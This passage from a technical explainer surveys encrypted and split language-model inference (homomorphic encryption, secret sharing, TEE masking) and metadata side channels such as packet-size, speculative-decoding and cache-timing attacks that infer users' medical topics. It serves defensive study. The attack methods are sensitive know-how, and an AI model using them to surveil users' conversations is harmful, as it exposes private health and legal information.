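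Another homomorphic scheme, TFHE, handles one number at a time and can evaluate any function by table lookup while it bootstraps. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined CKKS and TFHE. A softmax over 1,024 scores took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the many exponentials and TFHE for the single division.

These functions take a larger share of the time during decode than during prefill. Yu and colleagues found that non-linear steps took more than 70 per cent of decode time in *Cachemir*, because processing one token leaves many slots empty. During prefill, numbers from many tokens fill the slots, and matrix arithmetic took 76 per cent of the time in the THOR-style version that Fan and colleagues measured.

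### What approximate arithmetic does to the answer

CKKS leaves its noise in the result as a small error, whereas the toy example rounds it away. The polynomials and bootstrapping add more error. You et al. ran a 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B and found a relative error of 0.00035 in the final hidden states. Like ordinary rounding, even an error this small can decide between two nearly tied tokens, and a different token changes the text that follows. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) compares an encrypted model with the ordinary one step by step and reports that they output different tokens at some steps.

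Researchers often measure the overall effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Yu and colleagues report that their system increases perplexity by 1.4 per cent on average. An earlier system, PEGASUS, which uses one small lookup table for each function, increased it by 116 per cent.

Fan and colleagues tested how much error Llama-3-8B could tolerate by adding random errors to an unencrypted copy. Errors of up to about 0.002 in the non-linear functions did not raise perplexity. They point out that random errors may behave differently from the systematic errors of a real polynomial. They also set each polynomial's interval from sample texts, with a margin of 20 per cent. An unusual medical record could still produce a number outside that interval.

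### Splitting secrets among several machines

MPC usually relies on secret sharing. Suppose a number in the hospital's record is x = 5, a weight in the laboratory's model is w = 7, and two cloud companies each run one machine. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits are kept.

The hospital splits x = 5 into two random-looking shares, 62 and 43, and sends one to each machine. The shares add up to 105, which counts as 5 because only the last two digits are kept. The laboratory splits w = 7 into 18 and 89 in the same way. To add x and w, each machine adds its own two shares. The results are 80 and 32, which add up to 112, or 12.

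To multiply, the machines need three helper values that neither of them knows: random numbers a = 3 and b = 4, and their product c = 12. Someone has to prepare these in advance and split them in the same way. Then:

1. Each machine subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of w.
2. The machines exchange the results and add them up. Both now know d = x − a = 2 and e = w − b = 3.
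3. Each machine multiplies its share of b by d and its share of a by e, and adds both to its share of c. Machine 1 also adds d × e = 6.
4. The machines now hold 19 and 16, which are shares of the answer, 35.

This works because x = a + d and w = b + e, so

xw = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de = 12 + 8 + 9 + 6 = 35

| Value | Machine 1 sees | Machine 2 sees |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 62 | 43 |
| w = 7 | 18 | 89 |
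| a = 3 | 71 | 32 |
| b = 4 | 55 | 49 |
| c = 12 | 90 | 22 |
| d and e | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| xw = 35 | 19 | 16 |

The value d = 2 does not reveal x to either machine, because x could be any number, depending on a. The machines must use fresh helper values each time, because subtracting two values of d that used the same a would give the difference between two secret numbers.

If the cloud companies collude, they can add 62 and 43 to read the record, and they can recover the weights the same way. The party that prepares the helper values is also a risk, because it knows a and needs only d from one machine to calculate x. The machines can avoid this risk by using a longer cryptographic protocol to generate the helper values jointly.

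Communication is the main overhead. In Llama-3-8B, for example, each machine sends roughly 7 megabytes per token, because the inputs to each layer's weight matrices total 26,624 numbers of 8 bytes each, and there are 32 layers. This estimate assumes that the machines have already exchanged the masked weights, and it leaves out the helper values and the non-linear functions. The machines also have to wait for each other at least four times per layer, or 128 times per token. If each exchange between data centres takes 10 milliseconds, the waiting alone adds about 1.3 seconds per token.

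### Who can read what

CryptoNets, a Microsoft system from 2016, used homomorphic encryption to classify handwritten digits. Later systems such as BOLT and PUMA ran transformers using MPC, either alone or combined with homomorphic encryption, and PUMA scaled to a model with 7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues use only homomorphic encryption, arguing that MPC takes many rounds of communication with the user and requires the computing parties not to collude.

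Homomorphic systems usually hide the prompt but not the model weights. In the design by Fan and colleagues, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and they state that they don't try to protect them. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes the same arrangement. If the laboratory owns the server, this suits both sides, because the laboratory can read its own weights but not the hospital's record. If the laboratory rents the server, the cloud company can copy the weights. The laboratory could prevent this by running the homomorphic calculation inside a TEE. It would have to trust the TEE with its weights, but the hospital would not have to trust the TEE with its record.

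Encrypting the weights as well hides both the weights and the record from the cloud company. But the server can normally combine only ciphertexts made with the same key, and someone has to hold that key. A hospital holding it could decrypt the weights if it ever obtained the encrypted copy, and a laboratory holding it could decrypt the record.

One solution is to split the key so that several parties have to cooperate to decrypt anything. Zama has submitted protocols to NIST, the American standards agency, that do this for several homomorphic schemes, though not for CKKS. The protocols are secure only if fewer than a third of the parties are dishonest, or fewer than a quarter in some versions. So the hospital and the laboratory again depend on enough parties not colluding.

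Encrypting the weights also slows inference, because nearly all of a model's multiplications would then be between two encrypted numbers, which takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a plaintext one. In the THOR-style test by Fan and colleagues, multiplying encrypted numbers by plaintext weights took 38 seconds per layer and multiplying encrypted numbers by each other took 7, but the first group had about 200 times as many multiplications. Each multiplication between two encrypted numbers therefore took nearly 40 times as long, though the exact ratio depends on the shape of the matrices.

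The weights would take up more space too. With the settings in *Cachemir*, a full-size ciphertext is about 29 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers. At that size, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, although a system could use smaller ciphertexts for them.

| Design | Who could read the record, besides the hospital | Who could read the weights | Main cost |
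|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, plaintext weights | Nobody | The laboratory and whoever runs the server | Slow arithmetic |
| Homomorphic encryption, encrypted weights, split key | Enough key holders acting together | The laboratory, or enough key holders acting together | Far slower arithmetic and much more storage |
| MPC between the hospital and a server with plaintext weights | Nobody | The laboratory and whoever runs the server | Constant traffic with the hospital |
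| MPC between independent cloud companies | The companies, if they collude | The laboratory, or the companies if they collude | Constant traffic between the companies |

These designs generally assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could run a cheaper model or return a false summary, and the hospital could not directly detect it. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, discussed further under verification, are meant to make such cheating detectable.

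### How fast encrypted language models are

The fastest systems now process a short prompt in under half a minute. You et al. ran the prefill of Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. They cite 20 seconds for a later version of the system by Park et al. on the same type of hardware. For BERT-Base, a much smaller model that reads text but does not generate it, THOR took 602 seconds on one A100 in 2025. You et al. also reduced this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU.

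However, 128 tokens is only about 100 words. Some of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Park and colleagues therefore encrypt only the sensitive part. They ran Llama-2-7B on 4,096 tokens, of which the last 128 were encrypted. The hospital could send general treatment guidelines in plaintext, followed by the patient's encrypted details, if those fit into 128 tokens.

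Generating the reply is slower still. The same system took 33 seconds per output token, so a 200-token summary would take almost two hours. *Cachemir* (2026) keeps the key-value cache encrypted and reports under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, estimated by adding up separate timings of the model's parts. Yu and colleagues say their system is 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast.

In the *Static Bootstrap Placement* system, the server also chooses each token and feeds it back into the model under encryption, so the hospital can stay offline until the reply is ready. This takes far longer. GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) took 544 seconds to generate each token, even after improvements cut the number of bootstraps from 11,751 to 1,072. For Llama-3-8B, the projected bootstrapping time is about 26 minutes per token.

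| Measured by | Model | Input | Hardware | Prompt | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 encrypted tokens | 8 × RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | not measured |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 encrypted tokens | 8 × H100 | 25.3 s | not measured |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 encrypted tokens | 1 × H100 | 366 s | not measured |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 tokens, last 128 encrypted | 8 × RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s |
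| *Static Bootstrap Placement* | GPT-2 small | encrypted prompt | H100s | 4,630 s | 544 s |

Homomorphic encryption needs few messages, but they are large. The hospital turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers before encrypting it, so 128 tokens, or about 100 words, fill 16 ciphertexts. Each ciphertext is 29 megabytes, for a total of about 460 megabytes. A system can reduce this by sending smaller ciphertexts and letting the server bootstrap them. The hospital must also send the evaluation keys once in advance.

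### Hardware built for encrypted computation

AI accelerators are poorly suited to this work because they are optimised for low-precision multiplications, while homomorphic encryption needs exact arithmetic on large integers. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, can do 120 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second, compared with 33.5 trillion for the H100. This helps explain why the workstation cards beat the H100s on Llama-3-8B. On BERT-Base, however, the H100 beat a similar consumer card, mainly because the H100 can read the large evaluation keys and weights from memory faster.

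Adding GPUs speeds up inference less than proportionally because they have to exchange ciphertexts. You et al. found that eight GPUs processed the Llama prompt less than four times as fast as one.

Several companies are building special hardware for encrypted computation. Belfort, a spinoff of the Belgian university KU Leuven, presented an accelerator in September 2025 and raised $6 million, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). The EU is also funding Belfort's work on a dedicated chip. Niobium, an American start-up, announced a cloud service for encrypted computation called The Fog, planned for launch later in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Niobium brings fully encrypted AI workloads to the cloud with The Fog* (2026) reports the plan but gives no measured speeds for language models.

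Better mathematics could also help. In March 2026, DESILO (2026) presented a scheme for faster encrypted matrix multiplication, developed with Craig Gentry, who invented the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. The announcement contains no timings. Faster matrix arithmetic would help most during prefill, because non-linear functions take up so much of decode.

Smaller models need less computation to run under encryption. Google has used its HEIR software to build encrypted versions of a credit-card fraud detector and a recommendation model, and reports how fast they run on a single processor thread.

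### The Belfort chatbot

In November 2026, Belfort opened a chatbot called Bel-0 to the public for three days. It runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 under homomorphic encryption. Belfort describes it as the first large language model of its kind, although Cornami (2025) had announced an encrypted language model with DESILO more than a year earlier.

Bel-0 writes about two words per second, compared with 140 for an ordinary model, and costs more than 600 times as much to run, according to *WIRED* figures cited in Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*. It is still over 60 times as fast as the 33 seconds per token that Park and colleagues measured. Without details of Bel-0's hardware and encryption settings, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better methods and how much from more machines.

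The intended design would hide the conversation from Belfort, which runs the model, but the preview doesn't. Creating a key takes about an hour, so Belfort made one key for all visitors and stored it on its own server. Belfort can therefore read every conversation, just as an ordinary chatbot company can, and Clubic warns readers not to enter secrets. The model's weights were never secret, because Meta publishes them.

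Bel-0 also doesn't remember earlier questions, and it makes many mistakes. When a journalist asked for places to have lunch in one part of Brooklyn, it named restaurants all over New York. An 8-billion-parameter model can make such mistakes without encryption too, so the example doesn't show how much the encryption reduces accuracy.

Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green considers Bel-0 a major technical achievement but far from ready for practical use, according to Takvim's *Yapay zekaya yazdıklarınız artık size kalıyor*. Belfort plans to adapt the model to encrypted arithmetic and design its own chips. By 2029, it hopes to offer an encrypted cloud service that is cheaper and more efficient than running a model on one's own computer.

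## Splitting a model between trusted and untrusted machines

Split execution sends a model's matrix multiplications, in disguised form, to an ordinary GPU and runs the other steps in a trusted execution environment (TEE). It is far faster than homomorphic encryption because the GPU does ordinary arithmetic.

### Why designers split the work

GPUs with a built-in TEE are scarce. Many server CPUs have a TEE, but CPUs run language models slowly. *SpliTEE* found that a 3-billion-parameter model took 14 times as long in a TDX virtual machine as on an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which have a TEE, would avoid this delay, but a company cannot add a TEE to older or cheaper GPUs.

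The hospital may also want to hide its record from the laboratory. It could rent its own confidential virtual machine and run the model there, but then it would have the laboratory's weights. Giving each user a separate copy of the model also wastes GPU capacity. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of a model with 13 billion parameters, which takes up about 26 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte H100 has room for only three copies, and it cannot batch requests across them.

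### Masking a multiplication

Suppose the weight matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the TEE needs Wx for the secret list x = (5, 6). In advance, it picks a random mask r = (30, 50) and computes Wr = (130, 290). Then:

1. The TEE sends the GPU x + r = (35, 56).
2. The GPU returns W(x + r) = (147, 329).
3. The TEE subtracts Wr and gets (17, 39), which is Wx.

The TEE only adds and subtracts while the user waits. Computing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx, so the TEE does it beforehand and stores the result. It cannot offload this computation to the GPU, because the GPU's operator would then learn r.

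The TEE must use each mask only once. As with the helper values in multi-party computation, if two lists share a mask, the operator can subtract one masked list from the other to get the difference between the secret lists. The operator may also know one of the secret lists, since many services put the same instructions before every prompt. Subtracting that list from its masked version gives the mask, which unmasks every other list that used it.

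Masking works because W(x + r) equals Wx + Wr. Non-linear functions do not split this way. With squaring, for example, (5 + 30)² − 30² is 325, but 5² is 25. The TEE therefore has to compute softmax and the other non-linear functions itself. In a 28-layer model, SpliTEE outsources 169 multiplications each time the model runs, and the TEE does the steps in between.

Masks on ordinary numbers also leak a little information about the secret. If masks range from 0 to 100 and the GPU receives 104, the secret must be at least 4. Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), a system for conventional neural networks, avoids this by converting everything to integers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Every masked value is then equally likely, whatever the secret, as with the shares in secret sharing.

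Slalom can also detect a GPU that returns wrong results. In the example, the TEE could secretly choose the multipliers 2 and 1 and combine the rows of W in advance into 2 × (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (5, 8). It then checks that 5 × 35 + 8 × 56 equals 2 × 147 + 329. Both are 623. When the multipliers come from a large range, a GPU that does not know them is very unlikely to pass with a wrong answer.

The conversion to integers reduces accuracy. When the SpliTEE paper adapted Slalom's masking to a language model, using 8-bit integers, none of 100 replies matched the original model's, and only 20 per cent of the tokens matched.

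### SpliTEE: noise as a mask

SpliTEE keeps the model's usual floating-point numbers and uses Gaussian noise as the mask. It assumes that one company owns both the model and the machines, and runs the protocol correctly but studies everything the GPU receives. The weights are in plaintext on the GPU, so a laboratory that rented the GPU would expose its weights to the cloud company.

The noise has a standard deviation of Δ/ε, where Δ is an upper limit on how much the list can change when one token replaces another. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one item from a noisy result. If the company knows that a masked list came from one of two equally likely tokens, then with ε = 1 it can guess the right one at most 69 per cent of the time.

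That limit applies to one masked list, but SpliTEE sends new ones at every layer and for every output token. Under the standard rule, k lists at level ε have a combined level of √k × ε. After 100 lists at ε = 1, the combined level is 10, and the guarantee would allow the company to guess right almost every time. SpliTEE doesn't add up the levels across layers and output tokens, because a meaningful total would require an overwhelming amount of noise. It relies on a test attack instead.

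Larger masks also make the answers less accurate, because the numbers have only about seven significant digits. Adding 1,000,000 to 5.123456 gives roughly 1,000,005.1, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 5.1. At ε = 10, all 100 replies were identical to the unprotected model's, and at ε = 1, 84 were. At ε of about 0.08, only 10 were identical, though the other 90 had similar meanings. One of the seven weight matrices in each layer would need so much noise that SpliTEE keeps the multiplication by that matrix in the TEE.

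SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU on average, compared with 14 times for running everything in the TEE. With a 4-billion-parameter model, an 800-token reply took up to 36 seconds instead of almost 83. Confidential GPUs usually run large, well-configured models only a few per cent slower, so SpliTEE is mainly useful where they are unavailable.

### Talaria: masks without the weights

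*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* presents a system called Talaria, designed for a setting where one company owns both the model and the machines, and the company and the user both follow the protocol. The user's prompt goes to a confidential virtual machine, which runs every step that doesn't use the weight matrices, including softmax and choosing the next token. The weight matrices stay on the unprotected GPU.

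The virtual machine therefore cannot multiply W by r itself. The GPU multiplies W once by a public list, say p = (3, 5), and returns Wp = (13, 29). For each token, the virtual machine picks a secret number, say 10, and uses 10p = (30, 50) as the mask r. It can then calculate Wr as 10 × (13, 29) = (130, 290) without knowing W.

The real system mixes many public lists, by default half as many as there are numbers in x. If there were as many lists as numbers in x, the user could solve for W. The user could also work out W from enough pairs of x and Wx, so the company restricts what software can run in the virtual machine. The user checks that software through attestation.

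This method leaves part of x exposed. In the example, the company knows that the mask is a multiple of (3, 5), so it can choose a calculation in which the mask cancels out. Five times the first masked number minus three times the second is 5 × 35 − 3 × 56 = 7, and the secret list gives the same result, 5 × 5 − 3 × 6 = 7. The default setting exposes half the dimensions of x in this way. The Talaria paper acknowledges this and says its secrecy theorem applies to an idealised mask that covers every dimension.

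In the Talaria paper's tests, the system produced exactly the same replies as the unprotected model when both used the same random seed. SpliTEE's rounding errors suggest that this might not hold with much larger masks. Talaria also used less memory than running a separate copy of the model for each user, at 8.3 gigabytes instead of 16.2 for an 8-billion-parameter model with a short prompt. It also replied faster, and this advantage grew with the number of users.

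### Confidential Prompting: separating the user from the model owner

The fifth version of *Confidential Prompting* describes Petridish, which runs the whole service in one confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. The split is between programs inside that virtual machine, and no untrusted GPU is involved. The laboratory and its users don't trust each other, and none of them trusts the cloud company, but they all trust the chip makers and an open-source operating system that keeps the programs apart.

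Each user has a private program, which runs prefill on the prompt and keeps the resulting key-value cache. The laboratory's program then generates the replies for all users in batches. At every layer, it sends a query to the user's program, which applies attention to the prompt and returns the result. The laboratory's program does the same for the reply so far and combines the two:

A = (γ₁A₁ + γ₂A₂) / (γ₁ + γ₂)

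Here A₁ and A₂ are the attention results for the prompt and the reply, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their softmax denominators. If the denominators are 3 and 1 and the results are 10 and 2, the combined result is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2)/(3 + 1) = 8. The combined result is mathematically the same as that of ordinary attention, so the method needs no approximation.

The laboratory sends its weights to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The users' programs can read the weights during prefill but cannot send them out, because the programs have no network access.

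However, Petridish does not hide the reply from the laboratory, whose program produces it in plaintext. This is a serious gap for the hospital, because a summary repeats the most important parts of the patient's record. The laboratory's program also receives A₁. Li and colleagues argue that attention discards too much information for anyone to recover the prompt from A₁, but they do not prove it. They acknowledge that a dishonest laboratory could choose its queries to extract more, or insert an instruction to repeat the prompt. They assume the laboratory will not do this, and suggest that the user's program could watch for unusual attention patterns.

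On an H100, Petridish was up to five times as fast as giving each user a separate copy of the model, but still much slower than an unprotected service. Much of the delay came from messages between programs, which had to leave the GPU and return over its encrypted link. Turning off the GPU's confidential mode cut the total time to about a third. Talaria reports shorter delays than this approach, but it tested a version of the approach that processed 15 decoy prompts with each real one, which Petridish does not do.

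### Reconstructing prompts from disguised data

In its developers' own tests, Talaria cut token reconstruction from over 97.5 per cent to 1.34 per cent. This headline result is for one attack, TokenInfer, which trains a classifier to recognise tokens from their activations. It is an average over prompts from four datasets, including patient notes, on one 8-billion-parameter model. The developers also tested Talaria against TokenInv, which searches for an input that would produce the observed activations, and SentenceInv, which tries to recover the meaning of a prompt.

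| Protection | Attack | Tokens recovered without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talaria, prompts | TokenInfer | 97.6% | 1.3% |
| Talaria, replies | TokenInfer | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Talaria, prompts | TokenInv | not reported | 0.5% |
| Cape, which replaces words in the prompt before sending it | TokenInfer | 97.6% | 85% |
| SpliTEE at ε = 1, prompts | Trained language model | 72% | 13% |

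Talaria's developers also ran TokenInfer on only the part of the activations that the mask leaves exposed. At the default setting, it recovered 1.24 per cent of tokens in one dataset. When they masked only 1 per cent of the dimensions, leaving 99 per cent exposed, it still recovered only 6.35 per cent of tokens. This suggests that TokenInfer recovered few tokens because it used the exposed data poorly, not because the data contained little information.

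A company that owns the model could try a more direct attack, similar to the vocabulary search described at the start. In the first layer of the models tested, the input at each position depends only on the token there, so the company could compute the exposed part for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match. Judging by the algebra alone, this should recover nearly every token. Talaria's tests include three attacks, but not this search.

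SpliTEE trained a language model to rebuild prompts from the first layer's masked inputs. The table shows the percentage of the model's output tokens that also appeared in the real prompt. Without noise, 72 per cent did, rising to 89 per cent after GPT-5.4 cleaned up the text. The 13 per cent at ε = 1 is below the 22 per cent that two unrelated prompts share on average. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 but worked at 2,500, so ε = 1 leaves a wide margin against it. But it used data from only one layer at a time, so it did not test how much an attacker could learn by combining layers.

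Another system, TwinShield, outsources softmax and the multiplications inside attention, and disguises the data by shuffling and rescaling it. The SpliTEE paper calls this method ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, and notes that it has no security proof. Shuffling alone leaves the values unchanged, so an attacker who can compute the activations for each candidate token could still find the right token by sorting the computed and shuffled values and comparing them.

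The evidence for secrecy therefore varies a lot between designs. In the table, "the company" means the owner of both the model and the machines.

| Design | Prompt hidden from | Reply hidden from | Who else can read the weights | Evidence that the data sent out hides the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom's masking, adapted to language models | The company | The company | Whoever runs the GPU | Proof, if the masks are random and used once |
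| SpliTEE | The company | The company | Whoever runs the GPU | Proof for each masked list, attack tests for the whole system |
| Talaria | The company | The company | Whoever runs the GPU | Attack tests; the proof assumes a stronger mask |
| Petridish | The laboratory and the cloud company | The cloud company only | Users' programs, which cannot send them out | Argument from known attacks, with no proof |

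## What metadata remains visible

The designs described so far hide what the hospital sends, but not that it sends something. Metadata is everything observable about a request except its content, such as when it arrived, how large it was and how long the model took to process it. An observer can collect this information without breaking the encryption or the hardware. Cohere lists "timing, sizes, the model being called" among the risks that its TEE-based service doesn't fully remove.

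### What each observer sees

**The network.** The hospital's internet provider sees the hospital's address, the address it contacts, and the size, direction and time of every packet. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential services on many machines, notes that ordinary TLS exposes which clients connect, when and how often, and cites healthcare and legal queries as cases where this matters. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that the first messages of a TLS connection also reveal which software library opened it.

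If the service uses Oblivious HTTP, the relay operator sees the same metadata as the internet provider, but for all the service's users.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the hypervisor on the compute provider's host still handles the confidential virtual machine's memory, disks and devices, although it sees only ciphertext. It can therefore count the bytes that go in and out. The plaintext command headers that Gu and colleagues found also let it tell when the GPU is working. The size of the encrypted weights file strongly hints at which model is running, and the building's power meters show when the accelerators are busy.

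Traffic between machines can reveal the length of a prompt. In Llama-3-8B, each token adds about 131 kilobytes to the key-value cache (32 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 two-byte numbers). If one machine does the prefill and sends 131 megabytes of encrypted cache to another, the prompt had about 1,000 tokens.

A service that charges by the token must count each account's tokens. Its billing records may link a hospital's name to the time and size of every request, even if a relay hides the hospital's network address. A service that sells anonymous payment tokens in advance needs to know only how many the hospital bought.

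Other customers who share the hardware can infer metadata by measuring how much their workloads slow each other down. The attacker in *PAGE404* (2026) shares a GPU with the victim and estimates the length of the victim's prompt and reply from delays in moving memory pages, assuming that the GPU handles one request at a time. *NVBleed* (Marquez, 2025) found leaks through competition for NVLink connections and through the GPUs' performance counters. On Google Cloud, the leak crossed from one virtual machine to another and revealed which character someone was rendering in a 3D graphics program.

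The table assumes a service with a TEE, a relay, anonymous tokens and streamed replies, but without any of the traffic defences described below.

| Metadata | Network near the hospital | Relay | Compute provider's host | Billing system | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's address | yes | yes | no | not needed | no |
| Account | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Time of request | yes | yes | yes | only if it bills per request | sometimes, on shared hardware |
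| Request and reply size | yes | yes | yes | only if it bills by the token | estimate, on a shared GPU |
| Token rate | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model chosen | can often be inferred | can often be inferred | usually | if prices differ by model | no |
| Cache hits | from a shorter delay | from a shorter delay | from a shorter delay | if they earn a discount | yes, if they share the cache |
| Accelerator use | no | no | yes | if it bills by GPU time | partly, on a shared GPU |
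| Power draw | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Traffic between machines | no | no | yes | no | partly, on shared links |

### Why encryption preserves length

TLS usually encrypts data with AES-GCM or a similar cipher. The cipher turns the key into a long stream of random-looking bytes and combines it with the message byte by byte. The ciphertext therefore has as many bytes as the message, plus a constant C for headers and the authentication tag:

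size of ciphertext = size of message + C

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so packet lengths can reveal token lengths. Suppose a summary begins with the tokens "The", " patient" and " has", which are 3, 8 and 4 characters long, including the spaces. If each packet contains one token and 102 bytes of fixed overhead, the packets are 105, 110 and 106 bytes long. An observer subtracts 102 from each and gets 3, 8 and 4.

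*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the figure of 102 bytes on DeepSeek's chat website. DeepSeek's API puts up to three tokens in a packet, with about 264 bytes of overhead per token. A packet with 804 bytes of data must then contain three tokens totaling 12 characters, since 3 × 264 + 12 = 804.

Packet sizes still reveal information when the encrypted connection ends inside a TEE. The TEE uses the same kinds of cipher, so the host, the relay and the network all see packets of the same sizes as they would without it.

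### Inferring topics and text from packets

In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to write sentences that fit an observed sequence of token lengths. They reconstructed 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. The attack relied on services sending tokens one by one. Cloudflare responded that March by adding a random amount of padding to each streamed token.

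Microsoft researchers later showed that an observer can often identify the topic without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from commercial providers over ordinary TLS. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times, adding extra spaces at random so that caching would not affect the results. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the reply packets, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

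Each classifier's score combines precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations it finds). Guessing scores about 50 per cent. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. Conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to classify, with scores of 71 to 84 per cent.

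*Whisper Leak* projects that, for 17 models, an observer conducting mass surveillance could find 5 to 20 per cent of conversations on a target topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. However, McDonald and Bar Or had only 11,716 unrelated questions to test this with. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 2.6 in 10,000 (the 95 per cent upper limit). At that rate, an observer who found 20 per cent of the target conversations would get 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct ones for every 10,000 conversations, a precision of only 7 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their projections conservatively. The attack is more dangerous to a hospital whose traffic someone is already watching, because the observer has far fewer conversations to search.

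Zhang and colleagues tested whether existing defences stop such attacks. They sorted AI applications into seven common types and found full defences in only one, the chat websites that large vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. In the other six, they tried to place each conversation in one of 10 medical or legal categories, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Their classifiers were right for 73 per cent of medical conversations through GPT-4o's programming interface and 98 per cent of those on DeepSeek's chat website.

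A model provider may group or pad its packets, but this doesn't always protect the text all the way to the user. A chat application built on the model receives the protected packets, unpacks them and often sends the text on one token at a time, without padding. In tests of this arrangement, the classifiers still identified about 90 per cent of the categories. A hospital that uses such an application therefore has to check the connection between the application and the hospital's computers, as well as the one between the application and the model.

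Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed whole conversations. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and builds a collection of conversations with their packet patterns. A language model then writes a conversation that fits the victim's pattern. The attacker sends it to the application, compares the new pattern with the victim's and improves the guess. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation on average. But they built their medical prompts from structured data, as questions about which disease on a list best matched some symptoms. A free-form patient record would give the attacker much less to start from.

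*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for comparing these attacks. It contains 60,000 conversations, made by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 small open models. In the paper's tests, an observer with only packet metadata identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and the type of prompt, such as summarisation or coding, with 76.7 per cent. Guessing would give 10 and about 17 per cent. The observer had examples of every model and prompt type to learn from, which a real observer might not have.

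They also recorded teams of AI agents working on tasks together. An observer could identify a team's task from 10 kinds, including clinical reasoning, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, and could still detect a pattern when watching only one agent. Agents may reveal more than a single chat does because each kind of task has its own rhythm of model calls, tool use and waiting.

### Leaks from speculative decoding

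Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a faster method, such as a small model, to guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one step and keeps those that match its own predictions. One step might produce four tokens of a predictable phrase but only one token of an unusual drug name. If the service sends the tokens from each step together, the packet sizes show which parts of the reply were easy to guess.

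Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded each question many times and trained a classifier on the patterns. The temperature setting controls how varied the replies are. At a low temperature, the classifier was right between 77.6 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the method of speculation, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. With more varied replies, its accuracy on a vLLM server fell from 77.6 to 24 per cent, but it still identified almost every question on one research prototype.

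The attacker does not need to train the classifier on users' exact questions. When Wei and colleagues trained it on questions about 50 common diseases instead, it still identified the disease or symptom 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Padding every token to the same length still left the attack more than 50 per cent accurate, because a packet with four padded tokens is larger than a packet with one.

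A service that sent packets of equal size could still leak the pattern through their timing. Carlini and Nasr, cited by Wei and colleagues, demonstrated timing attacks on commercial models including GPT-4 and Claude. Network delays and busy servers add noise to these timings, so packet sizes are the more reliable signal.

### Leaks from shared prompt caches

When a service reuses a stored key-value cache for a prompt that begins like an earlier one, the first token of the reply arrives sooner. If different customers share the cache, one customer can time replies to test guesses about another's prompt.

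Suppose every prompt from the hospital begins with the same public template, followed by the diagnosis. The attacker sends the template with "asthma", then with "diabetes", and so on. If one version gets a noticeably faster reply, someone has probably sent that text recently. The attacker adds that diagnosis to the template and starts guessing the next words. The match has to begin at the first token, so the attack fails if the prompt starts with something the attacker can't guess.

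A service can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, or by adding a secret value for each customer (a cache salt) to the cache lookup. But then customers can no longer share cached text, such as a long public document. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that isolating caches on SGLang increased the typical delay before the first token by about 45 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several times over for smaller models under heavy load.

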